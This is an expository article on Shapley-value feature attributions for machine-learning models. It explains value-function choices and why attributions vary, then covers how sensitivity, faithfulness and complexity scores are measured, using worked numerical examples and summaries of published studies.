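# Combining Shapley-value feature attributions into one stable explanation

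## What a Shapley attribution is and why it varies

A Shapley attribution divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's input features. The model is a function $f$ fitted to past examples. It takes a list of numbers $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$, such as a loan applicant's income, age and debts, and returns a number, such as the probability of repayment. An attribution is a vector with one number per feature, $\phi=(\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d)$. It is meant to show which features mattered and by how much, which is what users want to know according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). An entry is positive if the feature raised the output relative to some reference output, and negative if the feature lowered it.

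Dividing a model's output among its features is easy when the model only adds them up, because each feature has its own term. Most models in use also contain interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, so part of the output can't be assigned to any one feature alone. The standard way to split these joint effects is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 in cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP, which now covers a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values for model predictions.

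### The formula and a worked example

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the idea with a company whose profit $v(S)$ depends on the set $S$ of employees who come to work that day. An employee's marginal contribution to a group is the profit with her minus the profit without her. That difference depends on who else is there, so the Shapley value averages it over every group she could join. For a model, the features take the place of the employees, and $v(S)$, the value function, is the output when only the features in $S$ are known. With $D$ for the full set of $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

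$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of all $d!$ orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. We can therefore also compute the attribution by revealing the features one at a time in random order, recording how much the output changes when feature $i$ appears, and averaging over orderings. The fraction also gives every subset size the same total weight, $1/d$. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) traces this uniform weighting to the requirement that the attributions sum to the prediction, and treats the weighting as a weakness because marginal contributions at some subset sizes may be more informative than at others.

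A small model will serve as the example from here on:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=2x_1+3x_1x_2.$$

The input to explain is $(1,1)$, where the output is 5, and an unknown feature takes the value 0. Two features have four subsets.

| Known features | Input to the model | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 2 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | (1, 1) | 5 |

Feature 1 adds 2 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, which averages to 3.5. Feature 2 adds 0 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, which averages to 1.5. The resulting attribution, (3.5, 1.5), assigns feature 1 all of its own term and splits the 3 units of the product evenly between the two features. The same arithmetic at any input gives $\phi_1=2x_1+1.5\,x_1x_2$ and $\phi_2=1.5\,x_1x_2$.

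### What it means for a feature to be unknown

The zeros in the table were a choice. Most models cannot run with a gap in the input, so something has to stand in for the unknown features, and the Shapley formula is silent about what. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write the three common options as one expression: keep the known features at their actual values, draw the others from some distribution $q$, and average the output,

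$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features. With a fixed baseline, $q$ puts all its weight on one reference point, such as (0, 0). The marginal option draws the unknown features from the reference data without regard to the known ones. The conditional option draws them from the cases that agree with the known features.

Suppose the reference data consist of two equally common points, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The three options then give three attributions for the same prediction.

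| Option | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | (3.5, 1.5) |
| Marginal | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 5 | (1.75, 0.75) |
| Conditional | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | (1.25, 1.25) |

The marginal row is an average of attributions computed against individual baselines. Against the baseline (1, 1), nothing changes and both features get 0, and the mean of (0, 0) and (3.5, 1.5) is (1.75, 0.75). Chen and colleagues note that marginal Shapley values are the mean of the baseline Shapley values for any set of reference points. In the conditional row, $x_1=1$ implies $x_2=1$, so either feature alone determines the whole output and they get equal attributions. Sarpong and Commey state more generally that the marginal and conditional value functions agree only when the features are independent.

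Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional option and then approximated it with the marginal one by assuming independence, which is one reason the name SHAP is used for different values. The conditional option is also hard to compute because the conditional distribution is typically unknown and must itself be approximated (*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). Estimating that distribution directly from the training rows can fail badly. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of an input whose feature values occur in no other row. Once any one feature is known, the only matching row is the input itself, so every feature receives the same attribution whatever the model does. A tiny amount of noise in continuous data is enough to cause this.

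None of the three options is right for every purpose. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for learning how the function itself works, and conditional values for learning which information it depends on, directly or through correlated features. A single baseline can suit a particular reader. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected loan applicant might want a baseline that matches her own age, so that all the credit goes to things she can change. But a carelessly chosen baseline misleads, as in one of Chen and colleagues' linear examples, where a man's sex receives an attribution of 0 if "male" is coded as 0 and −10 if it is coded as 1, because an all-zeros baseline represents a man in the first coding and a woman in the second.

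### Four properties, and the one that matters most here

Once the value function is settled, four properties single out the Shapley value.

- *Completeness*: the attributions sum to $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$, the prediction minus the reference prediction. Other names for it are efficiency and local accuracy.
- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same amount to every subset get equal attributions.
- *Null feature*: a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets 0.
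- *Linearity*: $\phi(a\,v+b\,w)=a\,\phi(v)+b\,\phi(w)$ for any two value functions $v,w$ on the same features and any numbers $a,b$.

Lundberg and Lee gave a shorter list of properties without symmetry, but Sundararajan and Najmi showed by counterexample that revealing the features in one fixed order also satisfies every property on that list. In the example model, always revealing feature 1 first gives (2, 3), which also sums to 5.

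All four are statements about $v$ and carry over to $f$ only in part. Take the model $2x_1$, which ignores $x_2$, with the same two reference points. Under the conditional option each feature gets 0.5, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Chen and colleagues describe a case from practice, a mortality model that never uses body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still assign it importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. Whether this is a defect depends on what the user wanted to know.

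Most of the theory of combining attributions depends on linearity: the Shapley attribution is linear in the value function $v$. This follows from the formula, which is a weighted sum of the numbers $v(S)$ with weights that do not depend on $v$. Hence a weighted average of several Shapley attributions is the Shapley attribution of the same weighted average of their value functions. Attributions need not be linear in the input, however. At $(2,2)$ the example model has the attribution (10, 6), whereas doubling the attribution at $(1,1)$ would give (7, 3).

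Linearity also requires using the same features in every computation. Sundararajan and Najmi report that conditional Shapley values violate linearity, and their example uses the functions $y^2$, $x$ and their sum. But they attribute $y^2$ to $y$ alone and $x$ to $x$ alone, while attributing the sum to both features. If all three computations include both features, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$, 2 from $x$ and 13.25 from the sum, so linearity holds in this example.

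### Four reasons why attributions differ

Two attributions that ought to agree can differ because the input or the reference data changed, the computation sampled only some subsets, or someone retrained the model. These kinds of instability call for different averages, and in some cases for no averaging at all.

**The input changes.** Neighbouring inputs have different value functions, so their attributions can be expected to differ somewhat. Lin and colleagues bound this difference for a model whose output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between inputs. Under the baseline and marginal options, every $v(S)$ also changes by at most $L$ times that distance. Under the conditional option, the factor rises to $L+2BM$, where $B$ is the largest absolute output and $M$ measures how fast the distribution of the unknown features shifts as the known ones change. Strongly correlated features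 can make $M$ large, so a small change in the input may change the attribution considerably even though the model is smooth.

Averaging over nearby inputs reduces this source of variation, but it is the most questionable of the four averages because the attributions may really differ between those inputs. The example model outputs 5 at both $(1,1)$ and $(1.25,\,2/3)$, but the product contributes 3 at the first point and 2.5 at the second. With the baseline $(0,0)$, the exact attributions are $(3.5, 1.5)$ and $(3.75, 1.25)$. Their average, $(3.625, 1.375)$, is more stable but is not the correct attribution for either point.

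**The computation samples subsets.** Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, and exact computation is intractable in general, so most software evaluates a random selection. In the example, an estimate from one random ordering is either (2, 3) or (5, 0), with equal probability, and never the correct (3.5, 1.5). With $n$ independent orderings, the standard deviation of the first entry is $1.5/\sqrt n$, or 0.15 for a hundred orderings. This is estimation error around a fixed target, so averaging more runs can make it as small as needed, given enough computing time. Chen and colleagues list exact algorithms that avoid this error for linear models and for tree ensembles under the marginal option, given a fixed set of reference points.

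**The reference data change.** For the marginal option, practitioners often use a sample of about a hundred rows instead of the whole training set. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same explainer twice on one trained credit model and one confidently rejected application. The top features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the second, with no overlap. The new sample of reference rows may not account for all of this difference, because the feature subsets the explainer drew could also have differed. This dataset has 16 features and therefore 65,536 subsets, the budget was at most 1,024, and the software did not let the experimenters fix which subsets it drew. But disagreement was widespread across the datasets, and the other three have at most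 ten features, few enough for that budget to cover every subset.

Averaging over many reference points is appropriate when the points come from one population that the user has chosen. Attributions computed with different rows from the same training data vary randomly around the attribution that the full data would give. Rows from a different population define a different value function. For example, comparing an older man with other older men answers a different question from comparing him with everybody, so the two results should not be averaged. A less obvious version of this problem arises when software compresses the reference data into a few cluster centres. Hwang and colleagues found that this makes reruns agree better, but the attributions can end up far from those that the full training data give.

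**The model changes.** Training involves random choices, and many models can reach nearly the same accuracy while relying on different features. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, and Vidal and Ferry (2026) discuss it in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. For example, the model $5x_1$ has the same outputs as the example model at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the two fit data containing only those points equally well. With the baseline (0, 0), the attribution is (5, 0) for $5x_1$ and (3.5, 1.5) for the example model, because the computation also uses their outputs at (1, 0), which are 5 and 2 respectively. The conditional attribution is (1.25, 1.25) for both. Lin and colleagues prove in general that models that agree on all realistic inputs have equal conditional attributions, while the baseline and marginal options guarantee equal attributions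 only for models that agree everywhere.

The size of the effect depends on the kind of model. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared the five most important features across 190 pairs of retrained models. It used the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. Two types of tree ensemble scored 0.80 and 0.76 on average, and a neural network scored 0.38, which amounts to two or three shared features out of five. These rankings are for the whole model, so they do not show how much the attribution of any single prediction changed. For single predictions, Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more disagreement than new reference rows on their two small datasets, of 392 and 988 rows, and less on the two with about 45,000, with exceptions for some types of model.

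Under the baseline and marginal options, averaging attributions over retrained models gives the attribution of the models' averaged prediction, because Shapley values are linear. This is what a user needs if the averaged prediction is the one in use. If the user has to explain a decision made by one particular deployed model, the average explains a different function.

### What a user wants from one combined explanation

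People tend to read attributions as a short ranked list and use it to make decisions, such as what to change in an application or whether to object to a prediction. They want one list that a rerun would reproduce, but that changes when the model begins to treat the case differently. They also need to know which value function and reference data produced the list, since the numbers mean little without them. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) combines the results of several attribution methods to make explanations more reliable. It uses a weighted sum, with non-negative weights that add up to one and may differ between predictions. Stability alone is too weak a goal for any such scheme, because a vector that never changes is perfectly stable but doesn't explain the predictions.

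The idea of combining attributions across similar cases goes back to *Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions* (Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura, 2019). The paper gives the example of a doctor who diagnoses flu by recalling similar earlier patients and what was decisive for them. Its method finds the training examples that most influence the model's error at the new input, attributes the prediction for each, and averages the results, weighted by influence, into a "consensus" attribution. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) instead weighted the examples by closeness to the input. They explicitly aimed for low sensitivity, meaning that the attribution changes little when the input does, as well as faithfulness to the model and simplicity. They called the method AVA, for Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents, and used linearity to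 prove that its output is also a vector of Shapley values. These are Shapley values for a blend of the nearby examples' value functions, and the proof does not establish how well that blend describes the input the user asked about.

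## How sensitivity, faithfulness and complexity are measured

Even when a Shapley attribution is computed exactly, there is no ground truth for checking whether it explains the prediction well. Researchers therefore score attributions on properties that a good explanation should have. Bhatt and colleagues aimed for low sensitivity, high faithfulness and simplicity, which they measure as low complexity. Each formula leaves several choices to whoever runs the test, and those choices can determine which method scores best.

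### Maximum and average sensitivity

Write $\phi(x)$ for the attribution at input $x$. To measure its sensitivity we need a distance $\rho$ between inputs, a distance $D$ between attributions, and a radius $r$. Bhatt and colleagues collect the points of the dataset that lie within the radius and have the same prediction,

$$N_r(x)=\{z\in\text{data}:\ \rho(x,z)\le r,\ f(z)=f(x)\},$$

and define maximum and average sensitivity as

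$$\mu_M(x)=\max_{z\in N_r(x)}D\big(\phi(x),\phi(z)\big),\qquad \mu_A(x)=\int_{N_r(x)}D\big(\phi(x),\phi(z)\big)\,P_x(z)\,dz,$$

where $P_x$ is a probability distribution centred on $x$. In their experiments the integral becomes a plain mean. They sample test inputs and a larger set of training inputs, find the training inputs within the radius of each test input, and record the mean and the largest distance between the attributions. They then average over ten such runs. Their $D$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and their $\rho$ is the largest change in any single feature.

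Another version replaces the real neighbours with small artificial changes to the input. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define maximum sensitivity as

$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|,$$

with no condition on the prediction. They estimate it by drawing random points $y$ within the radius and keeping the largest difference. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* treats average sensitivity the same way, as the expected difference under Gaussian or uniform noise with mean zero.

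For the example model $f(x_1,x_2)=2x_1+3x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0), the attribution at (1, 1) is (3.5, 1.5). The attribution at (1, 1.2) is (3.8, 1.8), a Euclidean distance of 0.424 from the attribution at (1, 1). At (0.9, 1) it is (3.15, 1.35), a distance of 0.381. If the neighbourhood contains only these two points and we ignore the condition on the prediction, maximum sensitivity is 0.424 and average sensitivity is 0.403.

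The sampled maximum can underestimate the true maximum but cannot exceed it. Both neighbours lie within 0.2 of (1, 1). If $\rho$ is the largest change in a single feature, so does (1.2, 1.2), where the attribution differs from the one at (1, 1) by 1.25. This is the true maximum for that radius, about three times the estimate. More samples bring the estimate closer to the true maximum, so two maximum sensitivities are comparable only if they use the same number of samples.

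### Choices behind a sensitivity score

Using real data points as neighbours has the advantage that the model may receive such inputs in practice. But a sparse dataset may have none within a small radius, and widening the radius brings in cases that really are different. Adding noise can generate any number of neighbours at any distance, but some will be impossible, such as an applicant with 2.3 existing loans.

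The maximum depends on the choice of distance as well as the radius. If $\rho$ is Euclidean, the point (1.2, 1.2) is 0.28 away from (1, 1) and falls outside a radius of 0.2, which lowers the true maximum from 1.25 to about 0.90. The two distances differ more as the number of features grows. A change of 0.2 in each of a hundred features is a distance of 0.2 by the first measure and 2 by the Euclidean one.

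The same-prediction requirement is meant to exclude changes in the attribution that the model's behaviour justifies. For a classifier, this means the same predicted class, which is a loose condition because repayment probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as "will repay". For a numerical output, the requirement is far too strict. In the example, the outputs at the two neighbours are 5.6 and 4.5, which both differ from the output at (1, 1), so neither neighbour would qualify. The point (1.25, 2/3) has the same output as (1, 1) and would qualify, although its attribution differs by 0.354.

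Different attribution methods produce numbers of very different sizes, and Bhatt and colleagues divide each attribution by its length before combining them. In the example, the attribution (3.15, 1.35) is exactly nine tenths of (3.5, 1.5), so the two are identical after scaling to unit length and the change of 0.381 becomes 0. The other change shrinks from 0.424 to 0.037. Comparing scaled attributions shows whether the relative weight of the features has changed. Scaled attributions no longer satisfy completeness, so a user who relies on it needs the unscaled score.

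### What the 2020 experiments measured

Bhatt and colleagues tested six methods on three tabular datasets, with a small neural network for each: Adult (census data on income), Iris (flower measurements) and MIMIC (hospital records, used to predict sepsis). SHAP estimates Shapley values by weighted least squares, and Shapley Sampling estimates them by random sampling. The other four methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each feature, or a related signal that they pass back through the network. Average sensitivity was as follows.

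| Method | Adult, radius 2 | Iris, radius 0.2 | MIMIC, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.005 |
| Shapley Sampling | 0.168 | 0.345 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.050 | 0.066 | 0.028 |
| Gradient × input | 0.071 | 0.279 | 0.050 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.017 | 0.462 | 0.015 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.074 | 0.820 | 0.111 |

Integrated gradients is the most stable method on Adult, the plain gradient on Iris, and SHAP on MIMIC. Integrated gradients is the second least stable on Iris. These results don't support a general ranking of the methods.

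The SHAP figure of 0.005 for MIMIC has a second problem. In a later comparison with AVA, the same paper reports an average sensitivity of 0.47 for SHAP on MIMIC, 94 times as much. Both numbers also appear in the published version. The second comparison uses a radius of 10 instead of 4, which takes in less similar patients and may account for part of the increase. But the radius can't explain all the changes, because on Adult it falls from 2 to 1 while SHAP's maximum sensitivity rises from 0.060 to 0.68. With everything else fixed, a maximum over a smaller neighbourhood cannot be larger. (For the same reason, the paper's remark that sensitivity decreases as the radius grows can hold for the average but not for the maximum.) Some other setting must have changed between the two comparisons. It may be scaling, since the paper mentions unit length as a step "before doing aggregation", which may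 not apply to the first comparison. Neither figure therefore means much without the full protocol, and the two are not directly comparable.

### Differences between runs on the same input

SHAP and Shapley Sampling estimate the same kind of quantity, yet their sensitivities on MIMIC differ by a factor of 16. Sampling error is a likely reason, because estimated attributions vary slightly from run to run and a sensitivity test does not separate this variation from the effect of changing the input. The two methods may also have used different reference data.

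The effect can be large. In the example, a hundred random orderings leave a standard deviation of 0.15 in each entry, with opposite errors. Two runs at the same point then differ by 0.3 (root mean square), not far below the 0.381 and 0.424 that real changes in the input produce. It makes sense to run the explainer twice on the unchanged input first and report that distance next to the sensitivity. Bhatt and colleagues list a similar check, called identity, in an appendix. Their version counts how many entries differ between two runs, so it treats a rounding error the same as a complete reversal.

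For users who only look at the ranking, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a finer measure. They run the explainer 50 times on one input and estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution over those runs. For two features with distributions $p$ and $q$, the separation is

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)},$$

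which is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if the top $k$ features, and no more, are all separated by at least a chosen threshold. For normal distributions with equal spread $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, the formula becomes $(2\Phi(z)-1)/\Phi(z)$ with $z=\Delta/2\sigma$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example the two Shapley values are 2 apart, so even ten orderings give a separation of about 0.98, treating the errors as normal.

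A low separation can also come from a near tie. If two values were only 0.1 apart, a hundred orderings with the same spread of 0.15 would still give a separation of just 0.41. The explainer would be no noisier than before, but the order of the two features would be close to arbitrary. Conti and colleagues used random forests to compare SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input. SHAP was at least as $k$-stable as LIME on between 74% and 100% of the inputs, depending on the dataset. On two of the four datasets, SHAP's attributions were practically identical from run to run, but this doesn't show how they react to a change in the input.

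### Dividing by the size of the change

Raw sensitivity does not account for how far the input moved. The simplest correction is to divide by that distance. Yeh and colleagues discuss the largest such ratio within a radius, which is called the local Lipschitz constant of the explanation. They prefer the maximum without the division because the ratio can be infinite where an explanation jumps, as gradients do in many neural networks.

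Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, raise a different objection. Two inputs can be close together and get the same class while the model processes them differently, and then the explanation ought to differ as well. In their toy example, a small neural network assigns slightly perturbed points to the original class, but its internal representation of some of them resembles that of the other class. They propose three relative scores. Relative input stability is

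$$\text{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\ \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon\right)},$$

where the inner divisions go entry by entry, $x'$ runs over perturbed inputs with the same predicted class, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Relative representation stability replaces the inputs in the denominator with the model's internal representations of them. Relative output stability divides by the absolute change in the logits, the raw scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities. Despite the names, higher values mean less stable explanations in all three.

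For the example we can treat the output of $f$ as the logit.

| | Move to (1, 1.2) | Move to (0.9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attribution | 0.424 | 0.381 |
| … per unit of input change | 2.12 | 3.81 |
| … per unit of output change | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Relative change in attribution per relative input change | 1.09 | 1.41 |
| Relative change in attribution per unit of output change | 0.36 | 0.28 |

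The move to (1, 1.2) is worse by the first and last rows, and the move to (0.9, 1) is worse by the other three. The last two rows correspond to relative input and relative output stability. Both become unreliable when a feature's attribution is close to zero, because the numerator divides by that attribution. At (1, 0), for instance, the attribution is (2, 0), so the relative change of the second entry is undefined. Irrelevant (null) features are common in practice, and a single one can dominate the score.

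Agarwal and colleagues computed all three scores for seven methods, including a random control, on 100 test inputs from each of three datasets, with 50 perturbations per input. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had the best representation and output stability with their neural networks. All methods had lower medians on input stability than on the other two scores, but I would not draw any conclusion from that because the three denominators are in different units.

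Dividing by the change in output is still current practice. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compare eight kinds of Shapley value with the score

$$\frac{\|\phi(x+\epsilon)-\phi(x)\|_2}{|f(x+\epsilon)-f(x)|+\delta},$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the perturbation and $\delta$ a small positive constant. The weak spot is an attribution that changes while the output does not. Moving from (1, 1) to (1.25, 2/3) gives 0.354 divided by $\delta$, which is 35 for $\delta=0.01$ and 354 for $\delta=0.001$. Because the scores also depend on the units of each dataset, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues convert them to ranks within each pair of dataset and model before averaging. They use the same ratio a second time, for perturbed inputs that cross the decision boundary, and there a high value counts as good because the explanation should differ when the decision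 does. Whether a change in the attribution counts as a fault thus depends on which side of the boundary the neighbour lies.

### Faithfulness correlation and infidelity

Faithfulness scores compare the attributions with what the model does when some features are missing. For a set $S$ of features, let $x_{[S\to b]}$ be the input with those features set to a baseline $b$. Bhatt and colleagues fix the size of $S$ and define faithfulness correlation as

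$$\mu_F(x)=\operatorname*{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x),\ f(x)-f\big(x_{[S\to b]}\big)\Big).$$

To estimate faithfulness, one draws random subsets of features of the chosen size, adds up the attributions in each subset, and runs the model on inputs with those features altered. The estimate is the Pearson correlation between these sums and the drops in the model's output.

In the example, removing feature 1 lowers the output by 5, from 5 to 0, and removing feature 2 lowers it by 3, from 5 to 2. The attributions are 3.5 and 1.5, so their correlation with these drops is 1. But any attribution that gives feature 1 more than feature 2 would also score 1, because two points always lie on a straight line. With more features the correlation is more informative, but multiplying all attributions by ten, or adding 100 to each, still leaves it unchanged for subsets of a fixed size.

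The results for the six methods show how much the correlation depends on the baseline. Each cell gives the correlation first for a baseline of zeros, then for the training average.

| Method | Adult, 2 removed | Iris, 2 removed | MIMIC, 10 removed | MIMIC, 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.37 / 0.47 |
| Shapley Sampling | 0.46 / 0.27 | 0.32 / 0.36 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.38 / 0.45 |
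| Gradient | 0.30 / 0.53 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.37 / 0.41 | 0.28 / 0.63 |
| Gradient × input | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.59 / 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 / 0.33 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.68 / 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.58 / 0.43 | 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.84 / 0.54 | 0.43 / 0.45 |

SHAP leads on the two smaller datasets with either baseline. On MIMIC with 20 features removed, the plain gradient ranks last with a baseline of zeros and first with a baseline of averages, although the model and the attributions may be the same in both cases. Removing 20 features is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the MIMIC data, which mentions seventeen. The experiment differs slightly from the definition. By their description, Bhatt and colleagues correlate the attributions with the output after removal rather than with the drop in output. For a single input, this only reverses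 the sign of the correlation, but if a run pools different inputs, the correlation also depends on how high their original predictions were.

Yeh and colleagues replace the correlation with a squared error. Let $I$ be a random change to the input, chosen to represent the removals of interest. Infidelity is

$$\text{INFD}(x)=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the drop in output that the attribution predicts, and the second is the actual drop. The estimate is an average over many random draws of $I$. In the example, removing one feature at a time gives predicted drops of 3.5 and 1.5 and actual drops of 5 and 3. Both gaps are 1.5, so the infidelity is 2.25 even though the correlation is perfect.

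The error of 2.25 comes from the interaction. Removing either feature destroys the whole product, worth 3 units, but the Shapley value credits each feature with only half of it. An attribution of (5, 3) would have an infidelity of 0, but it sums to 8 rather than the required 5. Among attributions that sum to 5, the lowest possible infidelity is 2.25. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that if $I$ removes random subsets with suitable weights, the Shapley value is the attribution with the lowest infidelity. Those weights put unlimited emphasis on removing all features at once, which amounts to requiring completeness. Under other removals, a different attribution has the lowest infidelity. When they scored explanations of handwritten digits by removing random square patches, SHAP had an infidelity of 1.20, and an attribution computed to minimise that score had 0.46.

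The infidelity formula multiplies each attribution by the size of the input change, so each attribution must be an effect per unit of the feature, as a gradient is. A Shapley value is already the feature's total contribution. The two coincide at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, because each feature changes by exactly 1. At (2, 2), the attribution is (10, 6). Removing the first feature lowers the output by 16 and removing the second lowers it by 12, so the correct infidelity is 36. Putting the Shapley values straight into the formula multiplies them by 2, which gives predicted drops of 20 and 12 and an infidelity of 8. This makes the explanation look more than four times better than it is. To correct this, one can first divide each Shapley value by that feature's distance from the baseline or, equivalently, let $I$ consist of zeros and ones that only mark which features are missing.

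Rescaling for other purposes also distorts infidelity. If we scale (3.5, 1.5) to unit length, its infidelity at (1, 1) rises from 2.25 to 11.7, while the correlation stays at 1. *Provably Better Explanations* uses attributions normalised to between 0 and 1, so its infidelity values depend on that normalisation as well as on the explanations.

### Complexity

Complexity is the easiest of the scores to compute, since it needs only the attribution itself. Bhatt and colleagues take each feature's share of the total absolute attribution and compute the entropy of the shares,

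$$p_i=\frac{|\phi_i(x)|}{\sum_j|\phi_j(x)|},\qquad \mu_C(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i\ln p_i.$$

The entropy is 0 if one feature has the entire attribution and $\ln d$ if all $d$ features have equal shares. In the example the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, which gives 0.611, close to the maximum of $\ln 2=0.693$. The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret. Here it is $e^{0.611}=1.84$, so the attribution is about as spread out as one divided equally among 1.84 features.

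Scaling the attributions to unit length doesn't change their complexity, and neither does changing their signs, so (3.5, −1.5) is as complex as (3.5, 1.5). Complexity does depend on the number of features, and values from different datasets are not comparable. Sampling error can also raise complexity by giving small non-zero attributions to features that should have none. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measure the same property as the sum of the absolute attributions divided by the Euclidean length of the attribution vector, which ranges from 1 to $\sqrt d$ and is 1.31 in the example.

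### How much instability the model can cause

A sensitivity score does not say whether a jumpy explanation is the fault of the explanation method or of the model. Lin and colleagues answer part of this question by limiting how far exact attributions can move. They start from the limit on each $v(S)$ described earlier: with the baseline or marginal option, it changes by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs, where $L$ is the model's Lipschitz constant. A marginal contribution is the difference of two such values, so it changes by at most twice as much. The Shapley value of a feature is a weighted average of its marginal contributions and obeys the same limit, and combining $d$ features into a Euclidean length adds a factor of $\sqrt d$:

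$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le 2\sqrt d\;L\,\|x-x'\|_2.$$

The bound is usually loose. The example model has no global Lipschitz constant because of its product term, but $L=6.66$ is valid while both features stay between 0 and 1.2. The bound then allows the attribution to change by up to 3.77 when the input moves to (1, 1.2) and by up to 1.88 when it moves to (0.9, 1). The actual changes are 0.424 and 0.381, about nine and five times smaller.

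Much of the slack arises because the proof allows every $v(S)$ to change by the maximum amount in the worst direction. Lin and colleagues also give a bound that uses the actual changes. If $\Delta v$ lists the change in $v(S)$ for all subsets, the attribution moves by at most $\sqrt{2/d}\,\|\Delta v\|_2$. Among linear rules that satisfy completeness and keep each attribution between the feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions, none has a smaller factor. For the two moves in the example, this bound gives 0.6 and 0.54, much closer to how far the attributions actually moved. But $\Delta v$ has $2^d$ entries, and anyone who has computed them all can calculate both attributions directly.

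With the conditional option, the larger factor $L+2BM$ takes the place of $L$. The extra term is there because the average output can change even if the model barely reacts to the known features directly. If the distribution of the unknown features shifts by a fraction $t$ of its probability and the outputs lie between $-B$ and $B$, the average can change by up to $2Bt$, and $M$ limits how fast $t$ grows with the distance. For normally distributed data, Lin and colleagues show that

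$$M=\tfrac12\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1})-\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})}$$

is large enough, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix and the $\lambda$s are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of its inverse. For two standardised features with correlation 0.5 this is 0.58. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 1.54, at 0.99 it is 5.0, and it goes to infinity as the features become identical.

Lin and colleagues tested the bounds on synthetic data with four features, two of them correlated, and a logistic regression. For each size of perturbation, they compared the attributions of 2,500 pairs of original and perturbed inputs. No attribution moved further than its bound. When they multiplied the model's coefficients by factors between 0.05 and 2, the largest observed movement changed in proportion, as the role of $L$ implies. Conditional attributions moved more than the others, and more so at higher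 correlations. With two identical features, the bound was infinite but the movement stayed moderate. Lin and colleagues call the bounds conservative and attribute this to using worst-case constants for the whole input space.

Their other experiments changed the model by varying weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training that tends to lower a network's Lipschitz constant. On a dataset of 4,898 white wines with eleven features, they could evaluate all 2,048 feature subsets, so they didn't need to sample subsets. With more weight decay, the Shapley values changed less under perturbation for all three ways of replacing unknown features. The same happened on three image datasets. Accuracy barely fell on the wine data and two of the image datasets, but strong weight decay reduced it on the third.

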